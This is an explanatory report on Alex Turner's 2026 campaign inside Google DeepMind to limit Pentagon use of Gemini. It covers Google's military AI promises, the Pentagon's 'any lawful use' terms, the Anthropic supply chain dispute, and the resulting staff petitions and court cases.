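# Alex Turner's Campaign Inside Google DeepMind for Limits on Pentagon Use of Its AI

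## Google's promises on military AI and the Pentagon's new terms

Alex Turner is an AI safety researcher who worked at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, until June 9, 2026. That January, he began campaigning to end Google's sales of cloud services to US immigration authorities. By late February, he was also trying to stop Google from selling its AI to the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Google signed such an agreement in late April, and *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported a wave of internal backlash. Turner published his account on July 15 in a long essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). He quotes private communications only with permission and warns that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations. The promises he wanted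 Google to keep are easier to check because most were public.

Turner studies alignment, or how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Before joining DeepMind, he spent several summers as an intern and then worked as a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. The center's founder, Stuart Russell, co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI and has campaigned against autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Turner described himself as one of hundreds of research scientists at DeepMind, with no direct power over contracts.

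Four Google executives had power or standing that Turner lacked. In early 2026 Sundar Pichai was Google's chief executive, and Thomas Kurian ran Google Cloud, the division that sells computing and AI to governments. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, was still its chief executive. Jeff Dean, Google's 30th employee, was its chief scientist and helped lead the work on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Hassabis and Dean had both signed a public pledge against autonomous weapons.

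### The condition of the 2014 sale

Google bought DeepMind, then a small London company, in January 2014. Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* quotes Hassabis as saying that the acquisition agreement ruled out any use of DeepMind's technology "for military or intelligence purposes". Journalists have worded the condition differently. TIME wrote in August 2024 of a promise about "military or surveillance purposes", while *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) referred to "military or weapons purposes". These differences are large, because intelligence agencies do much data analysis unrelated to weapons, and a ban on weapons would leave an army free to use the technology for logistics. Outsiders cannot tell which version is right without the contract's text.

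As Hassabis worded it, this was the broadest promise Google ever made about military AI, because it depended on the customer's purpose and did not allow weighing benefits against harms. It bound Google but covered only what DeepMind made.

Enforcement is less clear. Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* (2019) that the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement the year before the sale. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core technology for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical program able to do any intellectual task a person can. One source told him the agreement had solid legal backing, and another said all three founders sat on the board. But AGI did not exist, and Hodson does not report that the board had any power over ordinary military sales. The Oxford Martin School noted that three years after the acquisition, DeepMind still refused to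 name the board's members or confirm that they had met. TIME later reported that the board met only once.

The condition also became harder to apply over time. DeepMind's leaders sought more autonomy in 2021 but failed to get it, and in 2023 Google merged the lab with Google Brain, its other AI group. After that it was hard to say which technology was DeepMind's, and Google owned the company to which it had made the promise. TIME found that by 2024 Google was bundling DeepMind's technology into its cloud software and selling it to militaries, including those of Israel and the United States. When Perrigo asked Hassabis about the old contract in April 2025, Hassabis did not dispute that it had existed. He replied that "we've updated things recently", partly because the world had become more dangerous.

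### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

A staff revolt led to Google's next promises. The company had built AI for the Pentagon to analyze drone footage, under a program called Project Maven. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter against the work, according to Digital Trends, and dozens resigned in May 2018 (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Around the start of June, Google said it would not renew the contract (AFP, 2018, *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons*).

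That decision ended one contract and bound Google to nothing about the next. The lasting result of the protest was a set of AI principles, which Pichai announced on June 7, 2018 in a post that Google titled *AI at Google: our principles*. He called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Seven were objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and building for safety. A separate section listed four kinds of AI application that Google would not design or deploy:

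- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm, except that where there was a material risk of harm Google could still proceed if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
- weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to help directly in injuring them;
- surveillance technologies that collect or use information in ways "violating internationally accepted norms";
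- technologies with a purpose that goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The 2018 text allowed Google to weigh benefits against harm only under the item on overall harm, not under the one on weapons.

The weapons ban was narrow because it depended on a technology's principal purpose. It covered a missile's targeting system, but a company lawyer could have argued that it didn't cover a general-purpose model that drafts emails, writes code and can also rank targets, because injury was not the model's principal purpose. The principles also allowed Google to keep the Pentagon as a customer. Pichai said the company would continue working with the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

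The promises applied to all of Google, including DeepMind, but they were voluntary. Pichai named no outside reviewer, gave employees and the public no way to enforce the promises, and set no procedure for amending them. He did promise "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time", which left the company free to rewrite the list at any time.

Even so, Turner credits the principles with Google's decision later in 2018 to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. If he is right, Google kept an unenforceable promise despite the money at stake, at a time when thousands of employees had just shown that they were watching.

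### The 2018 pledge

That same summer, DeepMind and several of its leaders signed a separate public pledge. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, announced it on July 18, 2018 at an AI conference in Stockholm. The *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) commits signers to "neither participate in nor support" the development, production, trading or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Signers also call on governments to pass laws against such weapons and, "these currently being absent", hold themselves to the standard in the meantime.

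The pledge describes lethal autonomous weapons as weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018), the institute's own announcement, defines them more precisely as weapons that identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision to authorize lethal force. The announcement excludes the drones of the time, which humans controlled, and autonomous systems that only defend against other weapons, so an automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles is outside the pledge.

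Conn lists DeepMind among the organizations that signed the pledge and Hassabis among the individuals. The World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018) adds Dean, and Common Dreams (2018) adds Legg and Suleyman. Turner also names Raia Hadsell, a vice president of research at DeepMind, and Jay Yagnik, who leads large parts of Google's AI work. These signers were mostly people who built the AI. None of the lists includes Google as a company, its head, Pichai, or the head of its cloud business, Kurian.

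The pledge is short and strict. The word "support" covers much more than building a weapon oneself, and there is no exception for large benefits. The institute set up no body to hear complaints and no penalty for a breach, so a signer who broke the pledge risked only their reputation. The text has no procedure for withdrawing, and it does not say whether a signer had to quit an employer that violated its terms.

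### The staff letter of 2024 and the revision of February 2025

The conflict between these promises and Google's cloud business came up again inside DeepMind in 2024, when nearly 200 employees, about 5% of the lab, signed a letter dated May 16. It asked DeepMind's leaders to cut off military users and create a new body to keep them from using the technology. At a staff meeting in June, Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told employees that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that the cloud division's terms of service and acceptable use policy legally bound its customers. TIME reported that three months after the letter, Google had met neither of the employees' requests.

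Ibrahim's second point matters because a usage policy, unlike a statement of principles, is part of a contract with the customer, so Google can in theory enforce it. The acceptable use policy barred customers from using Google's products for violence that can cause death, serious harm or injury. But several Google workers told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company can see little of what government customers do on its infrastructure, which makes a breach difficult or even impossible to detect.

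Less than a year later, Google dropped the weapons ban. On February 4, 2025, James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, and Hassabis announced new principles in Google's *Responsible AI*. The new version has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Manyika and Hassabis described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead it, with companies and governments working together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". They did not mention that the list of excluded applications had been removed. Reporters noticed the same day, and SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote that the section was "now gone".

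Google's principles still include the promise to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, as well as the balancing test. The current text of Google's *AI Principles* commits the company to applications whose likely overall benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks", almost the same words as in 2018. That continuity gives some support to Hassabis, who told Axios in *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) that the company's values and intent had not changed. But the 2018 principles also included a flat ban on weapons, which Google removed in February 2025. Google would now judge for itself, in private, whether the benefits of a military contract that the old rules would have excluded outweighed its risks.

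Manyika and Hassabis added that Google would consider whether a project needs custom research or relies on "general purpose, widely-available technology". The 2018 principles had listed a similar factor, but it matters more without the ban because a standard chatbot sold to a military is a highly general-purpose product.

Like the old version, the new one binds only Google, which can change it again whenever it wants. It was still in force when Turner began his campaign; Google (2026) wrote in its annual responsibility report that the updated principles continued to guide its work.

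### What "any lawful use" means

The Pentagon, meanwhile, had set out to remove all the limits suppliers placed on its use of their AI. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. He wanted an "AI-first" force with the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. One of the strategy's projects would develop AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. On safety, he argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

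Near the end of the memo, Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered the under secretary for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, a period that ended on July 8 if counted from January 9. Turner describes this as a deadline for all AI contractors to accept the terms, but Hegseth addressed the order to his own officials and named no penalty for companies that refused. The practical effect was much the same, because any company that wanted to sell AI to the Pentagon could expect to find the clause in its contract.

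Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, reads the clause as removing every restriction by the supplier beyond what the law already requires (*Military AI Policy by Contract*, 2026). Under that reading, a ban on violence like the one in Google's usage policy would not apply to lawful violence. Tillipman thinks the phrase about "usage policy constraints" can also cover technical safeguards, such as a model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests. If so, a model that refuses a lawful military request is defective.

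The Pentagon's position has some merit. Voters can remove a government but not a technology company's board. A commander also needs to know that a supplier will not switch off a system during an operation, a risk that Tillipman says the Pentagon wanted to eliminate. The word "lawful" does set some limits, because the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures, and the statutes on foreign intelligence surveillance apply to the government whatever its contracts say. A promise to obey the law would offer substantial protection if American law directly addressed autonomous weapons and AI-driven surveillance.

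In early 2026 no federal statute required a human to approve each lethal attack by an autonomous weapon. The law of war still barred commanders from using such weapons against civilians, but it governs whom a weapon strikes and how, and does not require a person to make the decision. The specific American rules on autonomy in weapons are Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite, so a supplier who relies on them to keep a human in control depends on the Pentagon's continued agreement. In the same memo, Hegseth told officials to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with his strategy. He also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive requirements that do not come from statute.

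Tillipman writes that, in practice, the government is also "the first and often only interpreter in the moment" of what the law permits. Under the standard rules for federal contracts, a company that objects usually has to keep performing and seek relief later, normally in money. Many AI deals reportedly use a more flexible contract, the "other transaction" agreement, which the statutory disputes process does not cover, so the company has only the remedies it negotiated. Either way, a ruling comes long after the use the company objected to. Turner's example is the administration's campaign of strikes on boats off Venezuela. The Pentagon called the strikes legal, while independent legal experts saw possible war crimes in some of them, including second strikes on shipwrecked survivors. A supplier bound by an "any lawful use" clause would have had no contractual ground to withhold its AI from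 that campaign.

*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on Hegseth's memo, argues that the clause also shifts responsibility for managing risk from supplier to government, just as retirements, buyouts and layoffs are shrinking the Pentagon's contracting staff. Tillipman would prefer that Congress and the courts settle these questions, since a contract binds only the parties who signed it.

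### Surveillance and profiling

Personal data shows the gap in the law most clearly. American surveillance law mostly regulates how information is collected, such as when the police need a warrant to search a home or when an agency may intercept a call. But data brokers already sell much of what an agency might want to know, including records of where phones have been, what their owners bought and which apps they use. In early 2026 no general federal statute stopped an agency from buying such records without a warrant, and little in the law addressed what an AI system might work out from them. Turner pointed out to his colleagues in February 2026 that lawmakers did not write the surveillance statutes with AI in mind.

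For this reason he distinguishes surveillance, which is gathering data, from profiling, which is using data somebody already holds to draw conclusions about a person. Turner's example is concluding that someone dislikes the government. Suppose an agency buys a year of location records for a city. A human analyst could use them to follow a few dozen people. A language model could go through every resident's records, note who went to a protest or visited a certain lawyer or mosque, and write a short assessment of each person. The agency would then have a file on everyone, compiled from records it bought lawfully and without collecting anything new. A shortage of analysts used to limit this kind of work in practice, and cheap AI removes that limit.

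A contract that bans only "mass surveillance" may not cover the use Turner feared most, because an agency could say it was merely analyzing data it already had. His more exact term is "untargeted profiling", which means using AI to turn bulk data into judgments about individuals who are not already under specific investigation.

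## January and February 2026: from immigration contracts to military AI

In January 2026 federal agents shot dead two American citizens, Renée Good and Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis. The agents worked for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose immigration agencies, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection, were leading the Trump administration's deportation campaign. Hays reports in *Google staff call for firm to cut ties with ICE* that Good and Pretti had been observing federal agents. Turner set a recurring phone reminder that showed him a picture of Pretti, and he began to look into which technology companies supplied the agencies.

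### Google's business with the immigration agencies

Turner concluded that Microsoft and Amazon were more heavily involved than Google, but he had not expected Google to be involved at all. On January 28, DHS published its 2025 inventory of AI uses and named Google as one of several suppliers of generative AI to "improve the operational efficiency" of the department. Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that ICE also bought Google's cloud services through intermediaries such as the contractor ITC Federal.

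Turner adds two episodes that did not involve sales. In October 2025, Google removed apps from its app store that let people report sightings of ICE agents, as Apple also did. Google also gave data from a student protester's account to ICE without first telling the student. Turner says this broke a promise in Google's terms of service to email users before disclosing their information to the government, and that none of the terms' exceptions applied.

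Google replied that the immigration agencies were merely using commercially available cloud services. The company had earlier told the press that some of its DHS work involved basic cloud infrastructure open to many customers, according to HRD's *More than 1,000 Google workers raise alarm over company’s links to ICE*. Turner answers that he objected to Google serving ICE at all and never accused it of providing anything special.

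Google's reply does not address whether a company should choose its customers based on what they do, though it would be a good answer if critics had accused Google of building deportation software. Turner, however, offers no evidence that Google's products played any part in the two shootings, and "operational efficiency" could mean little more than help with office paperwork.

Many of Turner's colleagues had reached the same view. More than 900 Google employees signed a petition demanding that the company cut its ties with DHS, according to ThePrint's *More than 900 employees call on Google to end ICE, CBP contracts*, which drew on a Bloomberg story. They came from 16 product areas, and about 30% worked in Google Cloud. They wanted Google to hold a live question session with management, disclose the contracts and declare red lines, meaning uses it would rule out in advance. Google declined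 to comment. The number of signers later passed 1,000.

### Turner's theory of influence

Turner took the petition as evidence that petitions no longer worked. He assumed that Google's executives had prepared the company for the usual tactics, and he ruled out sit-ins, strikes and even a mass resignation of engineers, which he doubted he could organize anyway. He had the impression from the news that Pichai was a businessman who would not be moved by a speech about ethics but might respond to a threat to the business.

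Turner reasoned that a few people drive each team at an AI laboratory and are very hard to replace, while the company can fill most other jobs. He thought losing 100 ordinary research engineers would have little effect on Google, but that it might change a contract to keep 10 of its best. Then he remembered that Jeff Dean had condemned ICE in his posts and called the killing of Pretti "absolutely shameful". Dean helped lead the Gemini project, so Turner wondered whether he needed only Dean.

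Relying on one person also avoided a weakness that Turner saw in coalitions. If several senior researchers told Pichai that they would leave together over a contract, he could offer the most senior ones a retention bonus (Turner imagines $15 million). Once a few accepted, the others would doubt that leaving could achieve anything, and none of them would have known how committed the rest were to begin with.

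Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 is some evidence against this theory, because it came after thousands of employees had signed a letter against the project, and few of them were irreplaceable. But Bloomberg's reporters described employee activism as more muted in Trump's second term because the job market for technology workers had worsened. A worse job market makes a threat to resign less believable from most people, but not from someone like Dean. The weakness of Turner's approach was that it depended entirely on Dean's willingness to risk his position. Dean's posts showed that he cared about the issue, but not that he would threaten to leave over it.

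On February 9 Turner wrote to Dean directly. He said he respected Dean for speaking out and wanted Google to withdraw from the DHS supply chain, and he asked whether Dean shared that aim and how he could help. By Turner's account, Dean suggested emailing Pichai, Hassabis and Kurian.

Turner wrote to the three executives and has published the text. He said he had no objection to Google working with lawful administrations of either party. But he argued that ICE had gone well beyond its legal mandate by denying people due process and detaining citizens in facilities with little or no legal oversight, and he said that more than 1,000 people were missing from one such facility. He asked Google to immediately stop working with ICE, and with DHS more broadly, both directly and through intermediaries. A ban on direct contracts alone would have left the ITC Federal arrangement in place. He also warned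 of damage to Google's reputation, an argument that better fit his view of Pichai.

None of the three replied, Turner says. He went back to Dean and proposed lunch, at any time and place, to discuss what could really change inside Google. Dean agreed to a date a few weeks away. By the time they met, the Pentagon's dispute with another AI company had given Turner a more urgent subject.

### The ultimatum to Anthropic

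Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had worked with the armed forces since June 2024 and was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. Military and intelligence staff used Claude to analyze intelligence, plan operations and conduct cyber operations. Anthropic's contracts had never included using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, after months of negotiation, the Pentagon demanded that the company accept "any lawful use" terms without those exceptions, and Hegseth set a deadline of 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27.

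Hegseth threatened to cancel Anthropic's $200 million contract. He also threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk, which restricts the use of a company's products in military contracts. The government normally kept that label for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. His third threat was to invoke the Defense Production Act, which allows a president to direct private industry for national defense, and force Anthropic to supply Claude without the safeguards.

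Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on Thursday. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gave a different reason for each exception. Amodei rejected mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values. He argued that where such surveillance was legal, it was only because the law had not caught up with AI, which could assemble records bought without a warrant into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because the best current AI was too unreliable to run them, though he wrote that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defense one day. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the technology more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

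Anthropic's position on weapons was weaker than the 2018 pledge that Dean and Hassabis had signed. The pledge rules out letting a machine decide to kill, however well it performs, while Amodei objected only until the systems were good enough and had proper oversight. His other red line protected only Americans.

The Pentagon denied wanting either of the forbidden uses. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on X that the Pentagon had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He called the story fake and blamed "leftists in the media". Common Dreams reported that he was replying to a post by a Google scientist.

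Fortune (2026) suggested that definitions may partly explain why the Pentagon would not agree to exclude these uses if it did not want them. Parnell could be right that mass surveillance is illegal if he meant intercepting Americans' communications, and Amodei could be right that much of it is legal if he meant analyzing records bought from data brokers. "Human involvement" is also ambiguous, since it could describe an officer who approves each strike or one who only switches on a system that then picks its own targets.

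The negotiations apparently depended on such wording. On Wednesday night the Pentagon sent what its officials called a best and final offer. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the new text looked like a compromise but came with "legalese" that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will.

On Friday, Hegseth wrote on X that Anthropic's true aim was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (Peacock, 2026) reproduces the post in full. A day earlier, Amodei had said that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Hegseth exaggerated, since Anthropic's two exceptions were general rules fixed before any operation began. But his concern was real, because somebody has to decide whether a given system counts as fully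 autonomous, and a supplier with a contractual right to enforce its rule has some say in that decision.

The punishment is harder to defend because, as Turner points out, a government that dislikes a company's terms can ordinarily buy elsewhere. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose contractors who shared its views, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. He also noted that two of the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

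President Trump ordered all federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, as The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic* (2026) reported. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately. Taken literally, this ban would have forced companies such as Amazon and Google, which sold Anthropic computing power and also did business with the Pentagon, to choose between the two.

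The same day, Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) disputed his authority to do this. The company argued that under the statute on supply chain risks, a designation could cover only the use of Claude in Pentagon contract work, so a contractor could keep using Claude for its other customers. The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic on March 5, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said the letter applied only to this narrower use, and Turner also writes that Hegseth backed down on the wider ban. But Turner thinks the post had already done harm, because businesses could not be sure whether the government would punish them for using Claude. Anthropic challenged the designation in court in March.

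Google was negotiating with the same department and could now see the consequences of refusing. Turner concluded that Google should refuse too, because one company alone was easy to punish and a second refusal would make the Pentagon's position much harder. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that Friday.

### The channel message and the petition to Dean

On February 26, the day Amodei refused, Turner posted in an internal channel where DeepMind staff discussed current events. He cited press reports that Google was "close" to allowing all lawful uses of Gemini for classified work. According to the same reports, Google had already agreed to such terms for the Pentagon's unclassified work and had removed some of the model's restrictions. If so, the agreement Turner hoped to prevent would extend those terms to classified work.

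Turner spent most of the message explaining why the word "lawful" should not reassure anyone, citing the boat strikes off Venezuela and gaps in surveillance law. He then listed Hegseth's threats and called on the industry to "stand strong with Anthropic". He overstated the threat to force Anthropic to supply Claude by describing it as nationalizing a laboratory. Hegseth had threatened to compel deliveries, not to take ownership. Turner ended by asking how staff could make Google uphold its AI principles under pressure to allow offensive military use without humans in control. Google had deleted the ban on weapons from those principles a year earlier, so they no longer contained the commitment he was asking colleagues to defend.

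More than 125 people responded with a heart. Turner kept posting in the channel over the following weeks, and he gives several reasons for doing so:

- He wanted silence to cost Google's leaders something in staff morale. Pichai stood to gain from signing, for instance by avoiding retaliation from the administration, and Turner was trying to build up costs on the other side.
- Senior people read the channel. A research scientist could not easily tell them what to consider, but he could post an argument where they would see it.
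- Employees who were uneasy about the contracts could see that they were not alone.
- He criticized the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement so that colleagues would recognize similar ones if Google offered them.

Later, some colleagues hinted in the discussions that they would leave if Google signed, in terms vague enough to deny. Turner understood that Google discouraged organizing directly in its large internal channels, so he noted who had reacted with hearts and approached them privately about a petition.

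The petition was addressed to Dean alone. Turner had dismissed petitions as a way to move Google's management, but he meant this one to show Dean that the people who built Gemini would support him if he acted. Turner believed Dean already agreed with him, because in February Dean had written publicly that mass surveillance violates the Fourth Amendment and is prone to political misuse. But he thought Dean did not see the problem as his to solve.

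With help from a few friends, Turner collected about 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google's research division within a day or two. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*, The New York Times soon reported on the letter and put the number at more than 100. The newspaper may have seen an earlier version, since signatures were still coming in that week. Turner had told signers not to share the text outside Google, and he says he never spoke to reporters during the campaign, even off the record. He still declines to publish the whole letter.

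In the parts that became public, the signers asked Dean to "do everything in your power" to stop any deal that allowed Gemini to be used to surveil American citizens or in autonomous weapons without human oversight. These were essentially Anthropic's exceptions, which also limited the surveillance restriction to Americans. In a footnote, the organizers told Dean that many signers opposed warrantless surveillance of "any citizens of the world" but had left this out to improve the chances of success.

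Turner came to regret that choice. Matching Anthropic's terms had made it easier for the companies to hold a common position, and American constitutional law gives its strongest protection to people in the United States. But the request left out everyone else, including most people in Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters. Turner also objects on tactical grounds, because the signers had given up something they wanted before anyone asked them to. If Google had made a smaller offer, they would have been bargaining down from a compromise. In the contract language he wrote in March, he asked for more protection for people who were not Americans.

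A separate open letter circulated among Google and OpenAI staff the same week. It asked both companies' leaders to put their differences aside and refuse what Anthropic had refused. "They're trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in", the signers wrote of the Pentagon's negotiators, a strategy that worked only while no company knew where the others stood. By Thursday evening more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed, some anonymously, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The Google signers were a tiny share of the nearly 200,000 employees at Alphabet, Google's parent company, which is one reason Turner preferred to concentrate on the people Google most needed to keep.

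### The Paris conference

Turner had learned of the ultimatum on Wednesday, February 25, while in Paris for a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a nonprofit founded in 2024. Stuart Russell, whose center at Berkeley had employed Turner, chairs its steering committee, and one of its working groups for 2026 dealt with red lines on subjects including autonomous weapons. Turner arrived at the venue, UNESCO's headquarters, expecting people to be talking about Anthropic, but he says nobody except him brought it up.

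Turner wanted statements from three scientists whom DeepMind's researchers respected: Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Bengio is the most-cited living computer scientist, and Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Turner is the only source for his approaches to them, which took place in private. He ran after Bengio outside the venue and asked him to support Anthropic's right to do business and to oppose unregulated killer robots. Bengio told him to send an email, and Bengio's office later declined to make a statement and gave no reason. Hinton was taking part remotely, and Turner hoped to reach him through the other two. Turner does not describe asking Hinton directly, so Hinton's silence cannot be counted as a refusal.

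At lunch Turner interrupted Russell's conversation and asked for a statement from him and from the association. Turner says Russell agreed without hedging, offered to try to recruit Bengio and Hinton, and said he would call a vote of the association and announce it at that afternoon's closing session.

The closing session is better documented, because Turner recorded the questions and answers and published excerpts. Turner asked Russell what he would say to Google and OpenAI, which were still negotiating. Russell said that the association was "likely to be polling all of the members" on whether to support Anthropic's right to refuse uses outside its contract. He said it "seems like that's up to them" whether the other companies should take the same stand. That answer surprised Turner, who had expected a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons to urge them to refuse.

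Mark Nitzberg, the association's interim executive director, then told the audience that "we will be asking the opinions of members" and directed people who had not joined to the membership desk. He asked for a show of hands on a statement supporting Anthropic, and Turner described the response as nearly unanimous. In his closing remarks, Russell called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" and said the association would try to hold an online poll "if we have time".

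These quotations support part of Turner's complaint. Nitzberg unconditionally promised to consult the members. Russell attached a condition each time he mentioned a poll. Turner acknowledges this in his essay, but his shorter article says only that Russell promised a poll. Nitzberg and Russell also proposed asking members to defend a company's freedom to choose what it sells, which is a more modest position than opposing autonomous weapons and one that even a supporter of such weapons could endorse.

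According to Turner, Nitzberg texted him a plan before the session. Voting would close on Thursday night. If the vote reached two-thirds support, Russell would sign a statement for the association. Otherwise he would sign one personally and invite others to join him. Turner paid the $75 membership fee to vote. On Thursday he found no poll, and Nitzberg told him the association would have to act after Friday's deadline. By Friday Turner understood that neither Russell nor the association would act. No poll or statement followed, and Nitzberg refunded the fee when Turner asked.

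Turner says that Nitzberg kept changing his explanation. In Turner's account, Nitzberg said that the association needed more time to draft a statement, that it did not know which principle to cite, and that joining a news story about Anthropic and the Pentagon had "pros and cons". He also wanted to improve the association's procedures for such situations first. Finally, he said that a statement was no longer needed because Anthropic had made its own.

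Lack of time was a fair reason for missing a deadline two days away, and Turner accepts it for the period up to Friday. It does not explain the following two months, when Anthropic was in court and Google had still not signed. The last explanation is the weakest, because the members would have been voting to support Anthropic's refusal. Some of the caution is easier to understand, since a young association that hopes to speak for a whole field has reason not to improvise a position on a fight with the American government. But the association had invited people to pay for membership so that they could take part in the decision.

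Turner kept writing to Nitzberg, asking for less public help, such as a private word from Russell to decision-makers at Google or just an introduction to them. He considers the lack of response more telling than the missing statement, because private help would have spared Russell the political consequences of openly opposing Trump. On March 30 he wrote that he still hoped to find a way to pursue "our shared goals", and he says Nitzberg never answered. Russell, Bengio and Nitzberg may remember these exchanges differently. The early comments under Turner's essay on the forum LessWrong include no reply from them or the association.

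All three men, and Hinton, had endorsed a general version of the position Turner wanted when they signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. Its more than 300 signatories wanted an international agreement to prohibit certain uses of AI, such as mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. The appeal named no government or company, whereas a statement in February would have meant opposing the Pentagon by name while it was threatening to punish a company for its refusal.

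Other campaigners did comment in public, and not all of them supported Anthropic. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 groups that want regulation of autonomous weapons, said that Anthropic's work on AI-enabled military systems was alarming. The coalition's director, Nicole van Rooijen, called Anthropic's standards "a bare minimum of responsible conduct" (quoted in Day and Manson, *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*). An opponent of autonomous weapons could therefore have declined to defend Anthropic because its red lines were too weak, but Turner does not report hearing that reason from Nitzberg.

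## March 2026: the court brief, the warning memo and Jeff Dean

On Monday, March 9, Anthropic sued the Pentagon over the supply chain risk designation. The same day, 37 Google and OpenAI employees, including Jeff Dean, asked to file a brief supporting Anthropic. Turner had asked Dean to sign it, and then spent a week preparing a much larger request to him.

### Anthropic's two lawsuits

Anthropic filed two cases because Hegseth had designated the company under two laws. In San Francisco, it challenged the designation under a military procurement statute, which defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage a system to spy on it or disrupt it. In Washington, it challenged the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. As Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, that act lets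 a company go straight to the federal appeals court there within 60 days of the notice. Anthropic started the Washington case before it had seen the formal determination, which was dated March 3 and arrived on March 19, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

In the San Francisco case, Judge Rita Lin sided with Anthropic on March 26. She blocked the designation while the case continued, along with President Trump's order that all federal agencies stop using Claude. If the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, she wrote, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). The government appealed a week later. At a hearing on July 30, its lawyers argued, in terms that would apply equally to Gemini, that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate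 them as it would hardware.

Lin issued her final 59-page ruling on August 27. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that she found officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its own model. She struck down the designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with Anthropic.

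Anthropic did worse in Washington. On April 8, three appeals judges declined to pause the designation under the 2018 act, although they thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" in the meantime (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). On September 25 they ruled two to one against the company. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted a month earlier (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).

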